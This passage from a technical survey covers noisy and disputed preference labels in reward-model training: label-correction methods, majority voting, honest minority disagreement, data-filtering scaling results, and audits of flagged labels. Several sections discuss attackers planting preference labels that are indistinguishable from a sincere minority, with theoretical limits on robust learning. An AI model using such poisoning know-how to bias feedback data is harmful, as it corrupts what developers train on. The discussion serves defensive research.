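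Detection was almost perfect on a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poor responses, but this is an easy case because the two responses often obviously differ in quality. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63% when trained with Hölder-DPO, 58% with ordinary DPO and 57% with robust DPO.

On the original HH-RLHF, however, deletion did better. Hölder-DPO estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong, and ordinary DPO trained without the flagged comparisons had a higher win rate than Hölder-DPO trained on all the data. Many of the deleted comparisons had harmful prompts that both responses answered instead of refusing. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from removing bad examples, as in PrefCleanBench, where deletion usually did better than reversal.

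RW-DPO also relies on the model's scores, but it can reverse a label as well as ignore it. Each label starts with a reliability of 1, and the method lowers this only if the model's scores contradict the label strongly enough. At one-half the label has no effect, and at zero it counts in reverse. Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. They also tested PLC-DPO, which blends each label with its reverse according to the model's scores. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means the method did as well as DPO.

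| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, true rate known | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | not tested | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even when given the true flip rate. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lost no performance as flips increased, but this may not be because they found the flipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would have, and it did as well as RW-DPO. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped.

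RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 12% of the unflipped ones. At a 10% flip rate, only about a quarter of the flagged labels were flipped, so by the break-even rule, deleting them would have lost information. In these runs, the flagged labels kept a reliability above one-half, so they still counted in the direction the annotator chose. This limits the damage when the method flags an unflipped label.

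### Is it better to train on every label or on the majority vote?

When several people label the same comparison, a developer can train on every label or only on the majority vote. Taking the majority vote removes isolated errors but also hides how divided the annotators were.

Majority voting loses a moderate amount of information on close comparisons. If three annotators each pick the better response 55% of the time, their majority vote picks it 57.5% of the time. That vote carries as much information as 2.25 separate labels, or 75% of the information in the original three. With many annotators, the share falls to about 64%.

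The loss is greater on clear-cut comparisons. Cheng and colleagues explain that a vote is informative only when either result was plausible, which is true of only about one item in √m when there are m annotators. This is why majority voting gained less from extra annotators in their analysis. If nearly all the items are close, the two approaches improve at almost the same rate.

Using every label loses this advantage when the model of the labelling process is wrong. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026) proves that in that case, even when some linear model classifies every item correctly, training on raw labels can produce one that points in an almost unrelated direction. Training on majority votes from enough annotators finds the correct classification.

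Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores responses using only accuracy and length, with one weight for each. The table shows the result of training it on every honest label, with none of them flipped and an unlimited number in these proportions.

| Response A compared with response B | Relative number of comparisons | Annotators who prefer A | Model's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
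| One point more accurate, one unit longer | 10 | 95% | 98% |
| Equally accurate, one unit longer | 10 | 90% | 78% |
| One point more accurate, three units shorter | 1 | 55% | 25% |

Weights of 4 for accuracy and 1 for length would rank A first in every row. But the training loss also depends on how closely the model matches the percentages. The model can't match all three percentages, so training fits the larger groups better and gets the smallest group's ranking wrong. Taking the majority vote of five annotators moves the percentages in the first two rows close to 100%. Training then gives A a probability of about 58% in the last row, so all three rankings are right.

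Reward models are closer to the case where the model's assumptions are wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all annotators respond to quality in the same way and that only the difference in scores affects their choices. Real annotators differ in reliability and interpret instructions differently, and their mistakes can cluster by topic. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, mixing annotators of different accuracies is usually enough to remove the benefit of extra raw labels.

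A large network avoids some of the problem because it isn't limited to two weights. If it could fit each row separately, it would rank all three correctly from the raw labels. But Cheng and Duchi prove that, even with a flexible model, no convex loss on single comparisons works for every pattern of preferences under a standard way of ranking three or more responses by how often each one wins. Combining several comparisons for each prompt does work if there are at least as many comparisons as responses.

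Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so to take majority votes a developer would have to buy more labels or pool those on similar comparisons. Where several labels exist, storing them all makes sense because individual votes can't be recovered from a majority. Majority votes are probably safer for training a reward model to pick the best response. Raw labels are better when the size of the reward gap matters, because voting inflates it. Cheng and colleagues' analysis suggests that a model can learn from every label at the faster rate if it uses estimates of each annotator's reliability.

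## What is lost when the suspect labels are honest disagreement?

A filter that treats dissent as error can delete nearly all of a minority's labels on the one subject where its members want something different from the majority. The size of the dataset and the reward model's average accuracy may hardly change, so the loss is easy to miss. Keeping every dissenting label isn't safe either, because attackers can produce exactly the same labels as an honest minority.

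### How much disagreement is honest?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each comparison. In MultiPref, four annotators chose a winner or a tie and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It included the high-disagreement comparisons that HelpSteer2's original release left out.

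A comparison counted as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one had a significant preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, or about 31% of the two combined. On 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others the opposite one.

The researchers then read samples of these comparisons and listed what the annotators could have disagreed about. The table shows the main causes. One comparison can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

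| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect differing tastes and readings of the prompt, not annotators' mistakes. That is probably right, but the exact share is uncertain. The last row of the table covers errors in the responses, such as an invented fact that one annotator missed. No row covers careless clicks, which can't be detected by reading the two responses. If someone clicked the wrong button on a pair of unequal length, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. Jha's comparison of experts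 with crowd workers, described earlier, is less vulnerable to this problem because two people took each side.

Forcing people to choose between responses can also create disagreement when they would accept either one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses each won a majority, so a dataset that recorded only one winner would lose the other acceptable responses.

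However, that figure is weak evidence of shared cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If most annotators had 1957 in mind, a filter would treat a label for 1963 as an error.

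### What do reward models do with a split vote?

When each response has a single score, a reward gap of zero could mean that all annotators consider two responses equal, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

In practice, the reward gap between two responses is often far from zero when annotators are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When annotators had strong opposing preferences, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties.

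They also trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. A difference of less than half a point between two responses counts as a tie, and a difference of more than 1.5 points counts as a significant preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. With the same average and a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer one response and 23% the other.

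Another version predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. The table compares these models with ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. The detection score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive comparison as more divisive than a randomly chosen one on which annotators agreed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

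| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Training an ordinary reward model on every label did not help it detect disagreement, so keeping the dissenting labels is not enough if the model cannot represent them. Predicting a variance improved detection without lowering accuracy. With a still modest detection score of 0.65, this method could help a developer decide which comparisons to send to more annotators, but it is too unreliable for deciding which to delete.

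AI judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. In the same study, a judge did so on 74% of the diverging MultiPref comparisons, about as often as when annotators agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should refuse a request, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A filter based on such a judge would tend to delete the labels of the more cautious annotators.

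### How a minority disappears from one subject

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons with one label each, and 5,000 of them are about bereavement. For these, 10% of annotators prefer replies that offer religious comfort and the rest prefer secular ones. The two groups have the same preferences on the other comparisons, where 5% of labels are mistakes. A developer trains three reward models and applies a consensus filter, which deletes a label only when all three models predict the opposite preference.

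The models easily learn that most annotators prefer secular replies, so the filter deletes 98% of the minority's labels on bereavement. Suppose it also deletes 80% of the mistaken labels on other subjects and 2% of all other labels.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 100,000 | 93,815 |
| Share of slips on other subjects | 5% | 1.1% |
| Minority's labels on all subjects | 10,000 | 8,950 |
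| Minority's labels on bereavement | 500 | 10 |
| Predicted chance that an annotator prefers the religious reply | 10% | 0.2% |

This filter is good by the usual measures, since it keeps 94% of the labels and removes four-fifths of the slips. Even a developer who checked each group's total would find that it kept about 89% of the minority's labels and 94% of the majority's.

Average accuracy also hides the loss. A reward model that always prefers the secular reply in bereavement comparisons and ranks all other comparisons correctly agrees with 99.5% of honest labels, even though it is wrong about every bereavement comparison for the minority. Its score is the same before and after filtering. If the developer filtered the test labels the same way, accuracy on bereavement comparisons would appear to rise from 90% to 99.8%.

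The filter removed the evidence that some people want a religious reply, though the unfiltered reward model already ranked the secular reply first. In the earlier example of a policy choosing between two responses, with a penalty weight of 1, filtering would reduce the chance of a religious reply from 10% to 0.2%. The developer might also want a model that offers religious comfort only to people who would welcome it. Five hundred labels might be enough to learn that, but ten almost certainly are not.

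Collecting more labels for each comparison doesn't protect the minority if the developer then takes a majority vote. With annotators chosen at random, the religious reply wins 2.8% of three-person votes and 0.9% of five-person votes. Keeping only unanimous verdicts from five people doesn't protect the minority either, because it removes 41% of the bereavement comparisons and almost all the rest favour the secular reply. Recent datasets still use rules of this kind. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a winner.

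### Do real filters remove honest minorities?

Experiments in neighbouring fields show the same effect, though none trained reward models. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits held by 20 computers. Each successive digit was rarer than the one before, and there were no attackers. Averaging the computers' updates gave 98.8% accuracy. Three robust rules that favour typical updates gave 80% to 90%, because the resulting classifiers learned only the two or three most common digits.

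Less drastic methods did better. Averaging the updates in random pairs before applying the same rules raised their accuracy to between 93% and 97%. A method that limits the size of each update without discarding any was as accurate as plain averaging.

Filters that remove whole annotators can also misclassify dissent as carelessness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three methods for finding spammers, people who answer without doing the task. In one dataset, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and earlier quality checks had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered a survey about their work, and 40 were spammers.

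On the harmful-language data, two of the methods beat removing nobody, but only when they removed few people. They did best when they removed 2% to 4% of annotators. At 4%, a method removes about five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remain. On the survey, no method ever beat removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators.

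The methods did badly partly because they flag unusual answers, and most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. If "not harmful" is the most common rating, someone who always clicks it will agree with others fairly often, and may look more reliable than a careful annotator with a minority view.

A better filter can reduce the loss. *FUSE* (2026) concerns federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in updates. An existing method that rejects updates based on their size caught 61% to 69% of malicious ones, but also rejected 22% to 36% of honest updates from the participants the model served worst. The paper's new method caught at least 86% of the malicious updates and rejected less than 10% of those honest updates.

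### When attackers and minorities produce the same data

Suppose instead that nobody in the bereavement example prefers the religious replies. An attacker controls 10% of the accounts, chooses the religious reply on those comparisons and labels everything else honestly. The dataset contains the same 500 labels as before. Any filter that uses only the prompts, responses and labels must treat the two cases identically, even with more data from the same sources. It will therefore either discard the honest minority's labels or accept the planted preference.

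Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. When a share δ of sources is malicious and the variance between honest sources' gradients is ζ², every training method has a minimum error proportional to δζ² on some problems, however long training lasts. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) concludes that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless the differences between honest sources are limited.

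The harm can fall mostly on a small group. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied classifiers that should give positive predictions to two groups at equal rates. They constructed pairs of data distributions that need different classifiers but cannot be told apart once an adversary has altered a share α of the data. If the smaller group is a share P of the population, the adversary can add a gap of at least α/(2P), capped at 1, between the groups' positive prediction rates while the classifier stays as accurate as possible. With 1% corruption, that gap is 5 percentage points for a group that is 10% of the population and 25 points for one that is 2%. The result covers the worst case, where the adversary succeeds at least half the time, and many real problems may be easier.

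An exception arises when one model can fit every honest source. Honest updates then become more alike as training goes on, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a robust method can reach the right answer if attackers are few enough. This could help when honest annotators judge different subjects. It doesn't help when they choose opposite winners on the same comparison, because a reward model given only the prompt and responses cannot satisfy both groups, though one that also receives information about the user could.

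Annotators with sincere views can also behave like attackers by submitting false labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that labellers may misreport their preferences to bring the final model closer to their own goals. An annotator who expects to lose the vote on bereavement might start choosing religious replies to other prompts too, even where they would normally prefer the secular one.

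### What information breaks the tie?

Random mistakes are easier than attacks to distinguish from minority views. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because one dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that random mistakes by two people on the same item may be 100 times less likely than a random mistake by one.

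But a small minority will also often produce lone dissenters. With four annotators on each bereavement comparison, exactly one belongs to the minority 29% of the time, and two or more do 5% of the time. Following the same person across many comparisons helps more. Someone who mislabels by mistake 5% of the time will dissent on about one bereavement comparison in 20, while a member of the minority will dissent on all 20.

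Telling honest disagreement from error requires records of who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) calls on developers to release individual annotators' labels and to recruit annotators as carefully as surveys recruit respondents. The paper acknowledges that even with better records, separating error from real variation is difficult in practice.

Knowing the source of each label also helps against some attacks. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proved that a learner can approach the best possible error if it knows which source supplied each item and more than half of the sources are honest. Applying a robust method to pooled data cannot achieve this. The error from corrupted sources shrinks as each source supplies more data, but adding more sources need not reduce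 it. For preference data, this favours asking each annotator for more labels over hiring more annotators.

However, the proof assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. An honest minority breaks this assumption, so knowing who gave each label is not enough to tell whether a group of dissenters is honest. The developer also needs evidence from outside the labels, such as how the annotators were recruited, or a sample of people it has verified.

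In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) give algorithms for cases where the untrusted data support several conflicting answers. The algorithms produce a short list of answers that includes an accurate one. The number of verified examples needed to choose among m answers grows only with the logarithm of m.

For the bereavement example, the developer could ask 30 verified users which reply they prefer. If 10% of all users want religious comfort, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. An attacker's invented preference would probably not appear. The sample has to come from the people the model will serve, because a sample drawn only from the majority would make a real minority preference look invented.

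Once a developer knows that a minority really holds different preferences, that minority's views may deserve more weight than its share of the population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single policy serves different types of user best by maximising their average reward. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A by 1 point and 10% prefer B by 20 points. B's average reward is 1.1 points higher, but A wins about 66% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would therefore rank A first.

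Finding the average requires some information about the annotators, and even a little helps. With feedback from every type of user, a method in the same family as DPO can learn the best policy, but Shirali and colleagues prove that no training loss of this kind can do so sample-efficiently. Respecting a minority's preferences can therefore also increase the amount of data needed.

### Which disagreement is worth filtering?

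Some dissenting labels express no preference, so a filter can delete them without losing anyone's values. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 57% of these cases the person had no real opinion. One annotator saw the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

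Filtering annotators by whether they agree with themselves is safer for minorities than filtering by whether they agree with others, because annotators in a minority pass if their own labels are consistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency between annotators, so a self-consistency filter would not obviously exclude one group more than others.

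Removing inconsistent annotators makes the remaining ratings stricter, because the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this improves a reward model. An attacker who took the time to rate consistently would also pass the consistency test.

Filtering also makes sense when both responses are useless, as with many of the poor prompts that PrefCleanBench's majority vote flagged.

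Other labels are sincere but harmful. If 10% of annotators prefer an answer that explains how to poison someone, a developer can reasonably exclude those labels without showing that anyone made a mistake. A written rule about dangerous requests works better for this than a loss threshold, which would also delete labels like the correct one in the earlier drug-dose example.

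## Do more data and larger models reduce the need to filter?

More data reduces the harm from random flips, but it does not correct errors that many labels share. The best evidence against filtering at scale is that large language models trained for long enough on unfiltered web pages predicted clean text better than models trained on filtered pages. This result applies only partly to feedback, because a large model can learn to recognise junk text and keep it apart from good text, but a flipped label is attached to a comparison that looks ordinary.

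### Why the best filter depends on the training budget

During pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of web data, before any human feedback. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the right amount of filtering at this stage depends on how long the model will train. They studied models that match images to captions, starting from 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose image and caption matched best.

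After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, training on the unfiltered data gave higher accuracy. By then, training had used each pair that passed the filter about 35 times, but each pair in the full set three or four times.

Goyal and colleagues assume that a pair's value halves after a certain number of repeats. In their fits, after about four passes, the best tenth of the data was worth less than fresh data of clearly lower quality. When they ranked the pairs with a newer quality score, the best choice for one image-recognition test was the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

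Repetition is less of a problem for feedback because developers often train a reward model on each comparison only once. But every deletion from a fixed set of comparisons makes the training set smaller, whereas a developer with a limited pretraining budget can replace a deleted page with another from the web until the good pages run out.

### When no filter beat five filters

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether language models perform best when their training data isn't filtered. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters.

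| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three checks and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a duplicate check and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

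They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets. At 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool gave worse results than using any of the first four filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion tokens of training. At 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered pool gave better results than all five filters if training lasted long enough. Larger models reached that point sooner.

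Repetition probably explains part of this too. RefinedWeb leaves about 87 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens repeats them about 126 times, compared with 16 times for the full pool. DCLM-Baseline, the strictest filter, leaves only 14 million. To check whether it had done worse only because of this shortage, Mohri and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens of equally filtered text. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

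They also added two kinds of junk to the pool, random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with random sequences nearly matched the one trained on the original pool. Shuffled pages improved the results after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one, and the model trained at that ratio was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page can still teach a model that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together.

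The larger the pool, the more training it takes before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten over a pool of 10 billion. Extrapolating this pattern to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times the 2025 estimate they cite for the largest training runs.

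The researchers reached similar answers by two methods, one that fixed the number of tokens per parameter and one that fixed the number of passes at four. Both methods rely on pools at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive, so the true figure could be quite different. The researchers still expect filtering to matter for budgets well below that figure.

### Why a flipped label is not like junk text

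Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model processes good and bad text in separate parts of the network, so the bad text does no harm. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks at once. The model learns every task as well as possible if it has enough capacity; otherwise, the tasks interfere with each other. The proof assumes that the inputs to different tasks have nothing in common, so each input identifies its task.

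Random strings come close to meeting that assumption, since they look nothing like an English page. Flipped labels don't meet it, because the prompt and both responses are the same whether the label is right or wrong. In a comparison between a full explanation of photosynthesis and "I don't know", for example, the reward model has no cue for treating a wrong label separately.

A test with the shuffled pages supports this distinction. Adding them improved predictions averaged over whole documents, but not predictions of a document's first token, which has no text before it to indicate whether the page is shuffled.

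The authors accept that wrong information in ordinary-looking text could do real harm. They expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. But they argue that such text is fairly rare, based on a small search for web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. An AI model judged whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer, and of the pages that did either, 0% to 8% contradicted it, depending on the subject. Wrong labels are probably more common in feedback. In the blind recheck of HH-RLHF described earlier, annotators disagreed with 13 of 100 labels.

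Mohri and colleagues also derive a formula for when filtering helps with wrong information. Suppose a question has one right answer and a share P of the relevant training examples give it. If a filter keeps a share h of the right examples and a share f of the wrong ones, it lowers the model's loss by

−log[P + (1 − P) × f/h]

The filter helps whenever f is smaller than h. The good filter from the earlier 100,000-comparison example keeps 85% of honest labels and 25% of flipped ones. It lowers the loss by 0.007 when 99% of the examples are right, and by 0.15, about 20 times as much, when 80% are right. The formula ignores the random error that comes from having fewer examples, so it describes very large datasets, where a filter only has to do better than random deletion. On smaller datasets, a filter has to meet the stricter break-even rule.

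Feedback datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. One of the largest open collections, from Liu and colleagues, has 40 million comparisons. Even if each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens, or one three-thousandth of the web archive. Each comparison also provides only one label, while a model pretrained on web text learns from predicting every token.

### Training reward models on 300,000 noisy labels

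*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests more directly how noise affects learning from feedback. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. The runs with noise trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels in those runs differed from the noiseless ones.

With noisy labels, true reward still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it for the smaller model, and 99% and 96% for the larger one. Under noise, a plain logarithm fit the smaller model's results just as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. On either curve, more noisy labels kept helping, but by less and less.

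The study suggests that noisy labels require more data so that the noise averages out, but it doesn't measure how much more. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² gives a rough estimate. If every comparison had the same 33.6% chance of a flipped label, matching the noiseless labels would take about nine times as many. The real factor is probably lower because most of the wrong labels were on close comparisons, where mistakes reduce reward only slightly. On the fitted curve, having only a ninth of the 300,000 labels would lose about a third of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000.

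The best filter for random flips is the same at any dataset size, but the benefit of using it slowly shrinks as the dataset grows. With 20% flips, the good filter raises the effective sample size by half, whether the dataset has 10,000 comparisons or 10 million. If reward follows the fitted curve, that increase adds about a quarter less reward at 10 million than at 10,000. The penalty for filtering too strictly also shrinks as the dataset grows.

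### When more data makes an error more certain

Extra data reduces the effect of chance, which helps only when most of the labels are right. If 30% of the labels on similar comparisons are wrong at random, a majority of 11 labels will favour the worse response about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so less than once in 10,000 times. In the earlier example, 70% of labels favour a long answer that is actually worse. A majority of 11 labels is then right about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost never right.

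*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for linear regression, which predicts numbers rather than preferences. In its example, about half of the training values are correct and the rest contain a small error linked to an irrelevant feature. With unlimited data, training on either the full dataset or a random subset wrongly gives that feature a weight of about 0.4 times the size of the error. But if a developer has at least four correct examples and trains on the subset that yields the best predictions of them, the model's error shrinks to zero as the data grow. This works for subsets of any fixed share below one half, so discarding more than half of the data can be worthwhile. However, the proof assumes a search through every possible subset, which is infeasible in practice.

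In a real training run, Liu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on about 80,000 checked comparisons. Training on 12 million more comparisons without filtering them didn't improve on that model, while adding comparisons that had passed their checks kept raising its scores.

Random flips are an unlikely explanation. Even if 40% of the labels were flipped, 12 million comparisons would carry as much information as 480,000 clean ones, which is six times the size of the starting set. Shared errors are more plausible because the researchers had already set aside the human-labelled comparisons, and AI labellers tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Repetitive or uninformative comparisons could also have contributed.

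The team later reversed labels from the discarded part of the full collection and added them to the training data. This raised its best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that most of those labels were wrong rather than merely difficult.

Scale also helps more with some kinds of judgement than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons derived from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. With more data, models of every size got better at spotting answers that looked good but were wrong or irrelevant. On questions with a known correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the larger models improved on more tests than the smaller ones did.

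On tests of subjective preference, performance did not improve steadily with more data or larger models. Wang, Lin and colleagues think this is partly because their models became less sensitive to style during training, while some of the test labels favoured longer or richer answers. Losing that sensitivity is an improvement if the labels' preference is a bias, but if users do want such answers, votes from a technical forum can't replace their feedback.

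Before the large runs, the team trained reward models on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums. The model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. The team then used only StackExchange, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding Reddit and Quora data would have helped, as adding low-quality pages did in pretraining.

### Do larger reward models need less protection?

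A larger reward model could recognise junk feedback better, but it can also memorise more flipped labels. Driss and colleagues have some evidence on which effect matters more. They used votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses, and mixed in 10,000 that the site had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users.

The bad votes did the most harm when there were few human votes to outweigh them. As the number of human votes rose from 10,000 to 100,000 across the mixtures, the flagged share fell from 50% to 9%. Giving each vote its own learned weight undid the damage in almost every case.

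In a separate experiment without the bot votes, the researchers learned weights using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Weighted training beat ordinary training at every size, including the largest model, which was 14 times the size of the one used to learn the weights. However, the researchers had chosen the weights to improve performance on science, mathematics and coding, so some of the benefit probably came from emphasising relevant comparisons rather than suppressing wrong labels.

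### Which feedback becomes safer to keep as data grow?

Real noise is rarely uniform. Pan and colleagues point out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. The resulting errors still average out if people choose the better response most of the time on each kind of comparison. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to other kinds of suspect feedback.

| Kind of feedback | What happens as the dataset grows | Case for filtering |
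|---|---|---|
| Random slips | They average out | Weaker |
| Errors on close comparisons | They average out if most labels are still right | Weaker |
| Recognisable junk, such as gibberish prompts | A large model can learn to treat it separately | Probably weaker |
| A fixed number of planted labels | Honest labels increasingly outnumber them | Weaker |
| Planted labels that remain a fixed share | The bias stays and the model becomes surer of it | Stronger |
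| A misreading or bias that many annotators share | The bias stays and the model becomes surer of it | Stronger |
| Honest minority preferences | A model with information about the user can learn them | Weaker |

Errors take more data to average out in some subjects than in others. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones, safety scores held up well, while scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell further. A developer might therefore need to filter feedback on the harder subjects long after the easier ones have enough data.

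When a shared error changes which response wins, a larger dataset helps only if the filter can recognise the error without relying on the reward model's scores. A filter that relies on those scores would delete the correct labels first, and would do so more consistently with more data.

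## How can a few trusted labels set the strength of a filter?

Relabelling a few hundred of the comparisons a filter has flagged usually shows a developer whether deleting the flagged comparisons would help. Most tests of filters skip this step, including Yeh and Li's benchmark, which therefore can't show how many deletions were mistakes.

A recent method for image labels may narrow this gap. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) looks for errors without using clean labels. In one test on human-labelled photographs, 90% to 96% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and it found about half of the errors. But measuring those rates required clean labels, and many comparisons, unlike most photographs, have no single right answer.

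### An audit of 200 flagged comparisons

Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons. The developer picks 200 of the flagged ones at random and asks careful annotators to label them again without seeing the original labels. If 50 of the original labels prove wrong, the estimated flipped share is 25%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. When 20% of the whole dataset is flipped, deletion helps only above the break-even share of 35%, so the developer should keep the batch. Deleting it would cut the effective sample size from 36,000 to about 33,600.

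A sample of 50 with the same result would have a margin of 12 points, too wide to rule out 35%. A sample of 100 would be just enough. Shares closer to the threshold require far more labels. If 32% of the audited labels were flipped, the developer would need about 930 labels to be confident that the true share was below 35%. Collecting that many is rarely worthwhile, because wrongly deleting a batch with 32% flips would lower the effective sample size by less than 2%.

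The flip rate of the whole dataset must also be estimated. If the estimate comes from another 200 random labels, the margin of error on the ten-point gap between 25% and 35% rises from 6 points to 6.6, which doesn't change the conclusion.

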